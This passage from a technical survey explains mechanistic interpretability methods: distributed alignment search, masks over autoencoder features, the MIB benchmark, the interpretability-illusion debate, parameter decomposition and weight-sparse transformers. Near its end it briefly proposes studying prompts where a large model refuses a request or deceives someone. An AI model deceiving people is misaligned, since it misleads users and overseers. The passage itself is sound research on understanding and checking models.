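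3. Run the model on both prompts. At a chosen layer and token, copy $k$ rotated coordinates from the source into the base, then finish the run.
4. Change $R$ so that the model gives a higher probability to the algorithm's answer. The model's weights stay fixed.

The swap is an interchange intervention, and researchers perform it on both the algorithm and the model. If $y^*(b,s)$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap, the training loss is

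$$\mathcal L(R)=-\sum_{b,s}\log P_{\text{swap}}\big(y^*(b,s)\mid b,s\big)$$

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

A circuit mask is trained to preserve the model's output, whereas DAS is trained to change it in the way a hypothesis predicts. DAS can therefore only find variables that someone has already hypothesized.

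Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and outputs whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". DAS found directions for both comparisons with 100% accuracy. It also reached 100% on a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. The hypothesised variable in that test was the relation between two words, such as "dog" and "mammal".

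The two perfect scores meant different things. In the language model, Geiger and colleagues could split the supposed relation into two parts that only identified the two words. The model had stored the words' identities, and later layers could work out the relation from them. In the equality network, they could not split the comparisons this way. Even when accuracy is perfect, it is therefore worth testing whether a simpler set of variables explains the same swaps.

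### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS needs the number of coordinates $k$ in advance. For an activation with 1,024 coordinates, a full search would take 1,024 training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with a mask and called the result Boundless DAS. For variable $j$, the mask value of coordinate $k$ is

$$(M_j)_k=\sigma\Big(\frac{k-b_j}{\beta}\Big)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{b_{j+1}-k}{\beta}\Big)$$

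The boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ are trainable, and the mask is high between them. The temperature $\beta$ sets how sharply it falls off. With boundaries at 0 and 3.5, the first six coordinates get these values:

| $\beta$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Training starts with $\beta=50$, when the mask is almost flat, and ends with $\beta=0.1$, when its values are close to zero or one. Testing uses a mask rounded to exact zeros and ones. A block of adjacent coordinates is enough because the rotation can move any direction into it, so the block's width is the only thing about it that training has to learn.

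In successful runs, each variable ended up with 5–10% of the space. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, that is about 200 to 400 directions for a yes-or-no variable. The published training objective has no penalty on width, so fewer directions might work.

### How Alpaca checks a price

Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to follow instructions. They told it to say yes if an item costs between two given amounts and no otherwise, then gave it a price. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time.

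They compared four algorithms. One checks whether the price is above the lower limit and leaves the upper limit to the output step. Another has a separate variable for each limit. A third uses the price's distance from the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range as a single item. All four always give the right answer, so telling them apart requires swapping internal values between inputs. Suppose the base has a range of 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50, and the source has a range of 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. Both answers are "no". If we copy only "the price is above the lower limit" from the source, the base answer should become "yes". A direction that carried only the source's final answer would fail this test because the base answer would stay "no".

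Wu and colleagues trained a separate rotation for each token position in seven of the 32 layers, with three random seeds. These are the best accuracies over all of them:

| Algorithm's variable | Best accuracy | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Above the lower limit | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Above the lower and below the upper limit | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
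| The range as a single item | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Choosing the best of many locations inflates the scores, but it does so for all four algorithms, so the gap between the limit checks and the other two is still informative. The top two rows don't contradict each other, because the first algorithm is a less detailed version of the second. Untested algorithms might score just as well.

They then tested whether the learned directions would work on prompts unlike the training prompts:

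| Test | Alpaca's accuracy on the task | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Range used in training, 5.49 to 8.49 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| New range, 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Irrelevant sentence before the prompt | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca gets wrong | 0 | 0.71 |

The new range rules out a direction that works only for particular prices. With "True" and "False", accuracy fell in the top layers at the last token, where the model is already preparing a specific output word. The final row is harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer, but the row's score of 0.71 is no better than the rejected algorithms' scores on ordinary prompts.

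The most useful control was a LLaMA model with random weights, which can't do the task. Boundless DAS still found directions in it with up to 69% accuracy, close to the 66% that a constant answer would score. It could even find directions that steered the random model towards "dog" and "give". But the accuracy dropped to 0% on every transfer test and on a second random model. A learned rotation can thus find ways to steer a network that computes nothing relevant, and here the transfer tests showed that they were spurious.

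The rotation for one location has 4,096² (16.8 million) numbers. A run used 20,000 training examples and took about an hour and a half on one A100 GPU. The whole study took about two weeks on 16 GPUs, or roughly 5,400 GPU-hours if they were always busy, similar to the total for the Edge Pruning project. Rotating ten token positions together would need 1.7 billion numbers, which Wu and colleagues considered infeasible for Alpaca. They expected the single-token version to work for a model with 176 billion parameters, whose rotation would have 205 million numbers.

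### Masks over sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that provides a ready-made set of directions. It learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction $d_k$ has a strength $f_k(h)$, and most strengths are zero on any given token. Researchers call these directions features and often label them by looking at the text that activates them.

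We can then train one mask value per feature and copy only the selected strengths:

$$h'=h_b+\sum_k m_k\big(f_k(h_s)-f_k(h_b)\big)\,d_k$$

In this version, anything the autoencoder fails to rebuild stays as it was on the base prompt.

A mask over dictionary features can only select from existing directions, whereas DAS can learn a new one to fit the hypothesis. This leaves the mask less room for overfitting, and the selected features may come with readable labels. But if the dictionary has no good feature for a variable, or spreads the variable over hundreds of features, no mask can isolate it well.

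### Results on shared benchmarks

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compares DAS with trained masks over three kinds of coordinate: the model's own coordinates, sparse autoencoder features, and principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most. The baseline swaps the whole activation vector. This comparison belongs to the track that tests how well a method isolates a specified variable. The benchmark's other track scores circuits.

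The benchmark's prompts separate variables that usually go together. For multiple-choice questions, the hypothesis is that the model first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. Suppose the base prompt has choices A, B, C and D with the right answer in fourth place, and the source prompt has K, M, P and R with the right answer in second place. Swapping the position should produce "B", while swapping the answer letter should produce "M". For facts about cities, swapping the country should change the answer about the country but not the answer about the continent.

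These are the interchange accuracies for Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The first number is the average over layers and the one in brackets is the best layer:

| Method | Answer position, simple questions | Answer position, science questions | City's country | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Mask over model coordinates | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
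| Mask over principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 48 (54) | 37 (56) |
| Mask over autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS was best in all four columns, partly because it is the only method here that learns its directions from the hypothesised variable. Mueller and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for the others. Its lead over the mask on the model's own coordinates still suggests that rotated directions are better units, but for the best layer on the science questions, DAS's advantage was only two points.

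The autoencoder features scored worse than the model's own coordinates in every column. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they scored slightly better in a few of the best-layer results. Mueller and colleagues used publicly available autoencoders and didn't tune every method exhaustively, so a dictionary trained for one of these tasks might do better. But the results are evidence against assuming that autoencoder features are automatically the right parts to mask.

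A high score in the best layer can also be trivial. When the variable was the answer itself, swapping the whole vector in Llama reached 100% on both kinds of question, because at some point the activation already contains the answer and the swap copies it. This whole-vector baseline shows how much of a score comes from choosing a layer and token where almost any swap would work.

No method clearly found the carried 1, the variable that turns 17 + 25 into 42 instead of 32. For Gemma-2-2B, scores were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest the models may not have such a variable, or may store it in a form that no set of directions can capture.

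The BlackboxNLP workshop then ran a public competition on the benchmark. As Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team entered the variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One passed the features through a small neural network during training, and the other used only a tanh function, which squashes each value into the range from −1 to 1. The simpler version improved on DAS for facts about cities in Llama-3.1-8B:

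| Variable | DAS | With tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) |

The version with the small network scored almost the same, so the improvement didn't come from the network's extra flexibility. On the carried 1, the tanh version scored 53 (65), no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues call for more controls because a flexible map may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

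### Directions that work through a dormant pathway

Even an ordinary linear direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that has three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, the hidden values are $(x,0,x)$ and the output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. Neuron 1 contains the input but doesn't affect the output, and neuron 2 could affect the output but is always 0, so only neuron 3 carries the input to the output.

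We can now swap the coordinate along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which ignores neuron 3. For a base of 1 and a source of 5, the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly because it uses the information in neuron 1 to push neuron 2 out of its usual state, which the network never does itself.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, some heads tell the name movers whether the repeated name came first or second. An MLP layer sits between these two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a name-position direction in this layer and in the residual stream. In the table, a fall of 100% in the logit difference would mean that the two names end up level on average:

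| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The third row is their main test. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, and a matrix compresses their activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions, called the matrix's null space, have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that lies in the null space and swapped along what was left. If the direction had worked in the normal way, this should have changed little, but most of the effect disappeared. For the residual-stream direction, the corresponding test reduced the fall only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

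Several of the researchers behind DAS disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They applied the null-space test to neuron 3 in the small network, the direction everyone accepts as genuine, and calculated that it keeps only 20% of its effect, so the test would reject it too. They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that the next matrix ignores, and that a genuine direction may include some of that variation.

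The 20% figure arises because removing the ineffective part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues didn't rescale it to unit length. The formula that Makelov and colleagues use for swaps assumes unit length. With rescaling, neuron 3 keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading direction. Without it, the misleading direction keeps 40%, more than the genuine one. Either way, the null-space test can't separate the two in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer makes the two directions trade roles. In GPT-2 small, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the residual stream, which are separate parts of the model.

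Wu and colleagues also regard flipping only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, compared with around 85% in the Alpaca study. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share one signal, so a single layer that reliably shifts the score by nearly half matters even if it rarely flips the answer. Both points are fair, because requiring high interchange accuracy would have ruled out this MLP direction but would also rule out a genuine component that carries only part of the signal.

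The two groups agree on the algebra and disagree about what a successful swap is evidence for. It does establish that a direction can control the output. If the claim is that the model normally uses the direction, further checks are needed:

- Swap the whole component. Here the whole MLP layer had no useful effect while one direction inside it had a large one, which is a warning sign.
- Remove the null-space part and measure how much of the effect survives, without treating this test as decisive.
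- Measure how much the remaining part varies on ordinary prompts. If it hardly varies, the model can't be using it to tell the prompts apart.
- Compare the component's output after the swap with its usual range. In GPT-2 small, the swap pushed the MLP layer's output outside that range.

It also helps to search the residual stream between the components that write the signal and those that read it. Makelov and colleagues consider this location less prone to the problem.

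### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation can only find variables that lie along straight directions, and there is good evidence that some concepts don't. Replacing $R$ with a flexible non-linear map could capture those concepts, but Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no limit on the map, any network matches any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce every output.

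Roughly, if every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After a swap, it can produce an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The map then does the computation that the analysis attributes to the network.

Their experiments support this. With non-linear maps, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the IOI task. The smallest trained Pythia models also matched the algorithm, although they can't do the task. In the equality task from the original DAS study, the first layer was easier to align than later ones, but this difference disappeared with more powerful maps.

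Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't apply if only linear maps are allowed. But this restriction assumes that the model stores information linearly, and where that is wrong, a linear search will miss real variables. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow in exchange for accuracy. They do report that the maps needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as a Pythia model trained, so a map's complexity contains information that its accuracy alone does not.

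For a study that uses non-linear maps, this means reporting accuracy at several levels of complexity, starting with a rotation, and training the same maps on a random network or a model that can't do the task. Transfer to new prompts is still worth testing, but it is weaker evidence than it was for Alpaca, because the theorem allows a map that works on every input. If a non-linear map found the carried 1 in Llama, for example, GPT-2 small would be a good comparison, since it gets none of the benchmark's additions right. If the same kind of map also found the carried 1 in GPT-2 small, we would learn little from the Llama result about how Llama adds.

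## Learning new parts or training sparser models when the existing parts do not fit

If a head or neuron does three jobs, a mask that keeps it keeps all three. One job can also be spread over several heads. In either case, no mask over heads or neurons can isolate the mechanism, however well we train it, and DAS requires us to hypothesise a variable first.

There are two ways to get better parts without naming a variable first. We can split a trained model's weight matrices into small pieces and learn which pieces the model needs for each input. Or we can train a new model whose weights are nearly all zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections, and then train an ordinary mask on it.

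### Splitting weight matrices into pieces

Each piece is a rank-one matrix, which measures how far its input points along one direction and writes that amount along another. For example:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=2\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

On the right, one piece uses the sum of the two inputs and the other uses their difference. On the input (1, 1) the difference is 0, so we can remove the difference piece and the output is still (4, 4). On (1, −1) we can remove the sum piece instead. But setting any single number in the original matrix to zero would change the output on both inputs.

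Different pieces matter for different inputs, so each input needs its own mask, whereas a circuit mask is the same for every prompt. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) learns the pieces and the masks together. It allows more pieces than the weight matrix has rows or columns, because a layer may contain more mechanisms than dimensions.

For each piece $c$ and input $x$, a small network predicts a *causal importance* $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. A value of 0 means that we can remove the piece on this input, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. A value of 1 means that we can't. SPD then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 and sets the mask to

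$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

A piece with importance 1 always stays fully on, while a piece with importance 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on. Training aims to make the pieces add up to the original weights, make the randomly masked model give the same output as the original, and keep the importances as low as possible. One random draw of the masks per training step is enough.

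Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD only on toy networks with known mechanisms, and it recovered those mechanisms. Two of these networks were too hard for an earlier method, which stored a full copy of the model's weights for every part and required knowing in advance how many parts an input uses.

### Why any combination of unneeded pieces must be removable

A circuit mask removes everything outside the circuit at once. SPD is stricter, because it requires the output to be preserved when any subset of the unneeded pieces is removed, each by any amount. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) explains what goes wrong without this stricter requirement.

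Suppose one piece adds 5 to a word's score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so a mask that drops both appears to lose nothing. But removing either one alone shifts the score by 5, so both are in use, and SPD's rule counts both as important.

Without this rule, the pieces themselves could also be meaningless. We could make a separate piece for each training prompt that gives the right output on that prompt, and assign it importance 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more piece, with importance 0 on every prompt, would make the pieces add up to the real weights. If we always removed all the unimportant pieces together, this decomposition would match the model perfectly, even though it only lists prompts and answers. Random masks rule it out because they partly switch on the pieces for other prompts, which ruins the output.

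The rule also makes it possible to combine explanations of single prompts. If one set of pieces is enough for one prompt and another set is enough for a second, both sets together should work on both prompts.

### From random to adversarial masks

Random masks show the typical error, which can be far smaller than the worst-case error. Suppose 100 unneeded pieces each shift a score by 0.1, half up and half down. Under random masks these shifts mostly cancel, leaving a typical error of about 0.3. If we keep the 50 that push up and remove the 50 that push down, the error is 5.

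The 2026 study therefore adds an adversary, in a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). The adversary adjusts the numbers $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the masked model's output as wrong as possible, but it can't alter pieces with importance 1. Training then has to adjust the pieces and importances until the output withstands the attack. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without an adversary, an attack could make the predictions worse than chance.

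But an unlimited adversary would be too strict a test. Every real network has some small interference like the shifts above, and we wouldn't want to call all 100 pieces important because of it. VPD therefore makes the adversary use the same $r_c$ for every prompt in a batch. A piece that raises a score on one prompt may lower it on the next, so a shared mask mainly exposes flaws that recur across prompts.

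VPD also penalises frequently used pieces slightly more than in proportion to their use. This favours splitting a piece that does two unrelated jobs on different tokens, because two separate pieces would incur a smaller total penalty.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. The model needs an average of 205 of them per token.

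The table gives the loss, which is the average negative log probability of the correct next token. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss:

| What runs | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, fully on | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
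| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

When the model runs with only the pieces that VPD marks as important, it assigns the correct token roughly a fifth less probability than the original model does. The text it generates still looks similar, but the explanation lacks most of what the original model learned in the last 88% of its training.

The attack results are worse. This is the KL divergence from the original model after different numbers of attack steps:

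| Steps | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

Giving all 50,277 vocabulary tokens equal probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so after 160 steps the attacked model does much worse than a uniform guess. The requirement that any combination of unneeded pieces be removable therefore holds only against weak attacks. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more robustness is achievable but can't say how much is enough. They suggest asking whether the decomposition survives the removals people are likely to perform in practice.

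There is better evidence that the pieces aren't arbitrary. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half to four times as many pieces available, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In their comparison, transcoders, which imitate an MLP layer with a much wider layer of sparsely active units, used nearly all the units available, splitting broad concepts into ever narrower ones.

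VPD also found a single pair of pieces, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, that is responsible for attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. Removing the interaction between the two pieces removed that attention in every head where it had been at least moderately strong. One of these heads, in layer 1, attends mostly to the previous token, and the job would usually be attributed to that head. No head mask could have isolated this job, because a head mask keeps or drops each head whole, along with anything else it does.

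### Six pieces or 150

An explanation with 205 pieces per token is too long to read. For single predictions, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the pieces and trained new importances that only had to preserve one word. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They compared different ways of finding the pieces responsible:

| Masks used in the search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", importances as masks | Probability of "her" under attack |
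|---|---|---|---|
| The importances themselves | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not given | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The search in the first row is close to ordinary mask training, and it finds six pieces. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two detect the verb and raise the score of pronouns. The same six pieces also produce "her" in "The lady lost her crown". They look like an excellent explanation, but they do nothing to suppress the parts of the model that would predict other words, so partly switching those parts on destroys the answer.

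Bushnaq and colleagues found more direct evidence with the prompt "< u , v >", where the model has to close the bracket. Removing a group of attention pieces in layer 1 from the original model lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same pieces from the set of 158 found with adversarial masks. With the importances as masks, the probability stayed at about 1.000, so this simple test would have made the pieces look unnecessary. Under attack, the probability fell to 0.021.

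They believe much of the published work on finding circuits with masks has this problem. The bracket result makes that plausible, though the training target probably explains part of the gap between 6 and 150. These searches rewarded a high probability for "her", so even the set of 150 gives it a probability of 1.000, compared with 0.586 in the full model. Training on the KL divergence from the full model would have penalised this difference and, even without an adversary, might have kept more of the pieces that lower the probability of other words.

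### Editing the model by hand

If researchers know what a piece does, they should be able to change it by hand and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ":D". They found six pieces in one MLP matrix that are active on the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all on the same character elsewhere. They replaced the direction that one of these pieces writes to with a direction that raises the score of "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, but had some side effects on other text.

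LoRA is a standard method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. A LoRA trained on 10 examples did better than the hand edit on the text around emoticons but worse on all other text. With 947 examples, it did better on both.

The edit confirms when this piece is active and that its output affects the prediction. Making the edit didn't require understanding how the model recognises that a colon begins an emoticon. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for emoticons, so the result doesn't show how often such an edit would work.

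### Training models with mostly zero weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI change the model instead in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron with only a few input and output connections is less able to combine several functions.

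They then trained masks for 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. The masks cover what they call nodes, which are single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. They trained the masks much as DiscoGP does, and couldn't get better results with hard concrete masks.

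For each task, Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one without the restriction on its weights) that predicts code equally well. To tune the settings, they ran 256 mask trainings for each combination of model and task, and the early ones were usually poor.

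The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects that a quote has opened a string, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening quote and copies its type to the end of the string. The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

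Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It measures nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. If the model works this way, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a high score for the circuit, because the unmasked model failed on inputs not used in the search.

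Gao and colleagues worked out only three circuits in this detail and chose them because they looked simple. Each took about a day of a researcher's time, including removing leftover nodes by hand. In the bracket circuit, they also rescaled some activations to make up for parts they had removed.

### How well the sparse circuits hold up

To validate each circuit, Gao and colleagues replaced every node outside it with that node's average over ordinary training text. The circuits could still do the tasks. When the researchers ablated only the nodes in the circuit, the model did far worse, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

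They prefer averages to contrast activations because contrast activations still contain whatever the two prompts share. In a task where the model has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, the prompts share the variable's name, so the mask wouldn't have to keep the part of the circuit that carries the name.

But the circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If we claim two values of a node mean the same thing, the test requires that swapping them shouldn't matter. If we claim a node is irrelevant, we should be able to give it any value it takes on ordinary text. The circuits meet the swapping requirement only on some tasks, and in early experiments, replacing irrelevant nodes with varied values was much harder than replacing them with averages. Similarly, the six pieces for "her" worked when everything else was off but failed when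 other pieces were partly on.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights in weight-sparse models have a clear role across all text, rather than on a chosen task. They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the change in predictions this reversed, on text not used to write the rule.

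By the strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model from Gao and colleagues had a reliable rule. In a pair of models with the same architecture, the share was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. For Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model, it was 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no short, reliable rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

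### Linking a sparse model to a dense one

A circuit in a specially trained model doesn't explain the model people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Training rewards the pair for matching the dense model's output even when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other.

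They then changed a single node in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense one. Changing the node for quote type from double to single made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

Both models had only four layers, and Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. The dense model may normally compute the answer in some other way, as may also be true when a DAS swap succeeds.

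### Cost and distance from large models

Neither approach is close to working on a model with billions of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B is about 120 times the size of the largest language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. VPD also has to train a network to predict the importances. Going by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it was used to explain. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to need better attacks, better importance networks and more efficient code. Decomposing a model only for a narrow set of prompts might take much less compute, but it would miss the pieces that those prompts don't use.

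Still, VPD works on an existing model, so its main obstacles are compute and robustness. Sparse models face a more basic obstacle, because Gao and colleagues estimate that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPUs get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and zeros scattered through a matrix prevent this. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They also haven't scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

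They propose building sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020, to learn which mechanisms to look for in larger ones. They also suggest bridging a large model to a sparse one on a narrow set of prompts, such as those where the large model refuses a request or deceives someone. Bridging would be more useful for studying a current model, because the sparse model would only have to reproduce one kind of behaviour. The sparse model's circuit would still need testing in the large model, since a bridge can be accurate on average and miss the computation that matters.

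## Checking that the masked model behaves like the whole model

A finished mask, rounded to zeros and ones, defines a smaller model that we can run like any other. The first checks compare this smaller model with the whole model on prompts that were not used to train the mask or choose its settings. These checks take far less compute than finding the mask, so they are practical even on a large model.

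### What the first checks establish

| Check | What to do | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out faithfulness | Ablate everything outside the circuit | The circuit can produce the behaviour on new prompts of this kind | Whether the whole model works this way |
| Completeness | Ablate the circuit and keep the rest | The rest can't produce the behaviour alone | Whether the circuit is specific to the task |
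| Minimality | Drop each part in turn | No single part is superfluous | Whether a different, smaller circuit would do as well |
| Worst prompts | Look at the largest divergences | Bad failures are rare among prompts like these | How the circuit does on other kinds of prompt |

Whether a circuit looks complete depends on what replaces its outputs. Suppose the circuit adds 3 to Mary's lead over John, and a duplicate mechanism outside it adds 2. If we replace the circuit's outputs with averages that favour neither name, Mary still leads by 2, which reveals the duplicate. If we replace them with contrast activations, the circuit contributes −3, so John leads by 1 and the circuit looks complete, even though the duplicate still adds 2 to Mary's side.

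Ablating a circuit can also destroy the answer because it leaves the model failing at almost everything. This may happen when the circuit includes every MLP layer, as DiscoGP's IOI circuit does. Measuring how much the ablation hurts performance on an unrelated task would show whether it has happened.

Testing minimality is feasible even for CodeLlama-13B, because we only have to test the edges that the mask kept. Dropping each of the 1,041 edges in turn would take about 17 hours at the speed used in the seven-year estimate for ACDC.

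### Looking at the worst prompts

An average can hide a group of prompts on which the circuit fails. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for such prompts with three published circuits. Two were the GPT-2 small circuits for IOI and for the task about years. The third was a circuit in a four-layer model that names the next parameter in the description of a Python function. For each task, they combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 contrast prompts in every possible way and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model:

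| Circuit | Mean | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 7.99 | 10.81 | 14.64 |
| Python parameters | 3.91 | 6.66 | 9.46 | 12.07 |
| Years | 2.09 | 3.77 | 4.63 | 5.31 |

On about one in a thousand IOI pairs, the circuit does no better than a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary (at most 10.8).

The worst IOI pairs often involved a kiss or a necklace. The researchers suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts. Seven of the ten worst pairs for Python parameters used the same contrast prompt, which contained a parameter called "file". The circuit then tended to predict "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain it. The worst pairs for the years circuit were unsurprising, since they combined a late year such as 94, which few two-digit numbers exceed, with a contrast year such as 01, which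 nearly all exceed.

Even the IOI average of 5.15 is far worse than guessing between the two names, partly because the contrast prompts were deliberately mismatched. They could differ in place and object as well as names, so the replaced activations carried information about another sentence. The results show that parts outside the circuit can strongly affect the answer, which is a problem for the claim that the circuit is the whole mechanism. Because of the mismatch, they don't show that the circuit fails on kisses when the contrast prompt also contains a kiss.

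uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also worked out how many prompts such a test needs. The simplest case is to take the largest divergence in the sample. With 59 independent draws, the chance that it is at least as high as the true 95th percentile is

$$1-0.95^{59}\approx 0.95$$

With 299 draws, the largest value is an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence. That value may be far above the percentile, and a tighter bound needs more draws. With 1,282 draws, the sample's 96th percentile is an upper bound on the true 95th percentile with 95% confidence. The roughly 400 prompts in the CodeLlama-13B study would have been enough for the simpler bound based on the largest value, and reading the worst few would have taken minutes.

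### Why one score at one size misleads

The recovered share can fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a share of 3.48 for a circuit in Pythia-70m, but only 0.07 for one in a Gemma model. Adding features usually moved the share closer to 1, but slowly, and sometimes moved it further away.

A share of exactly 1 can also be an accident. Suppose four parts contribute 4, −3, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, and we add them to the circuit in order of size:

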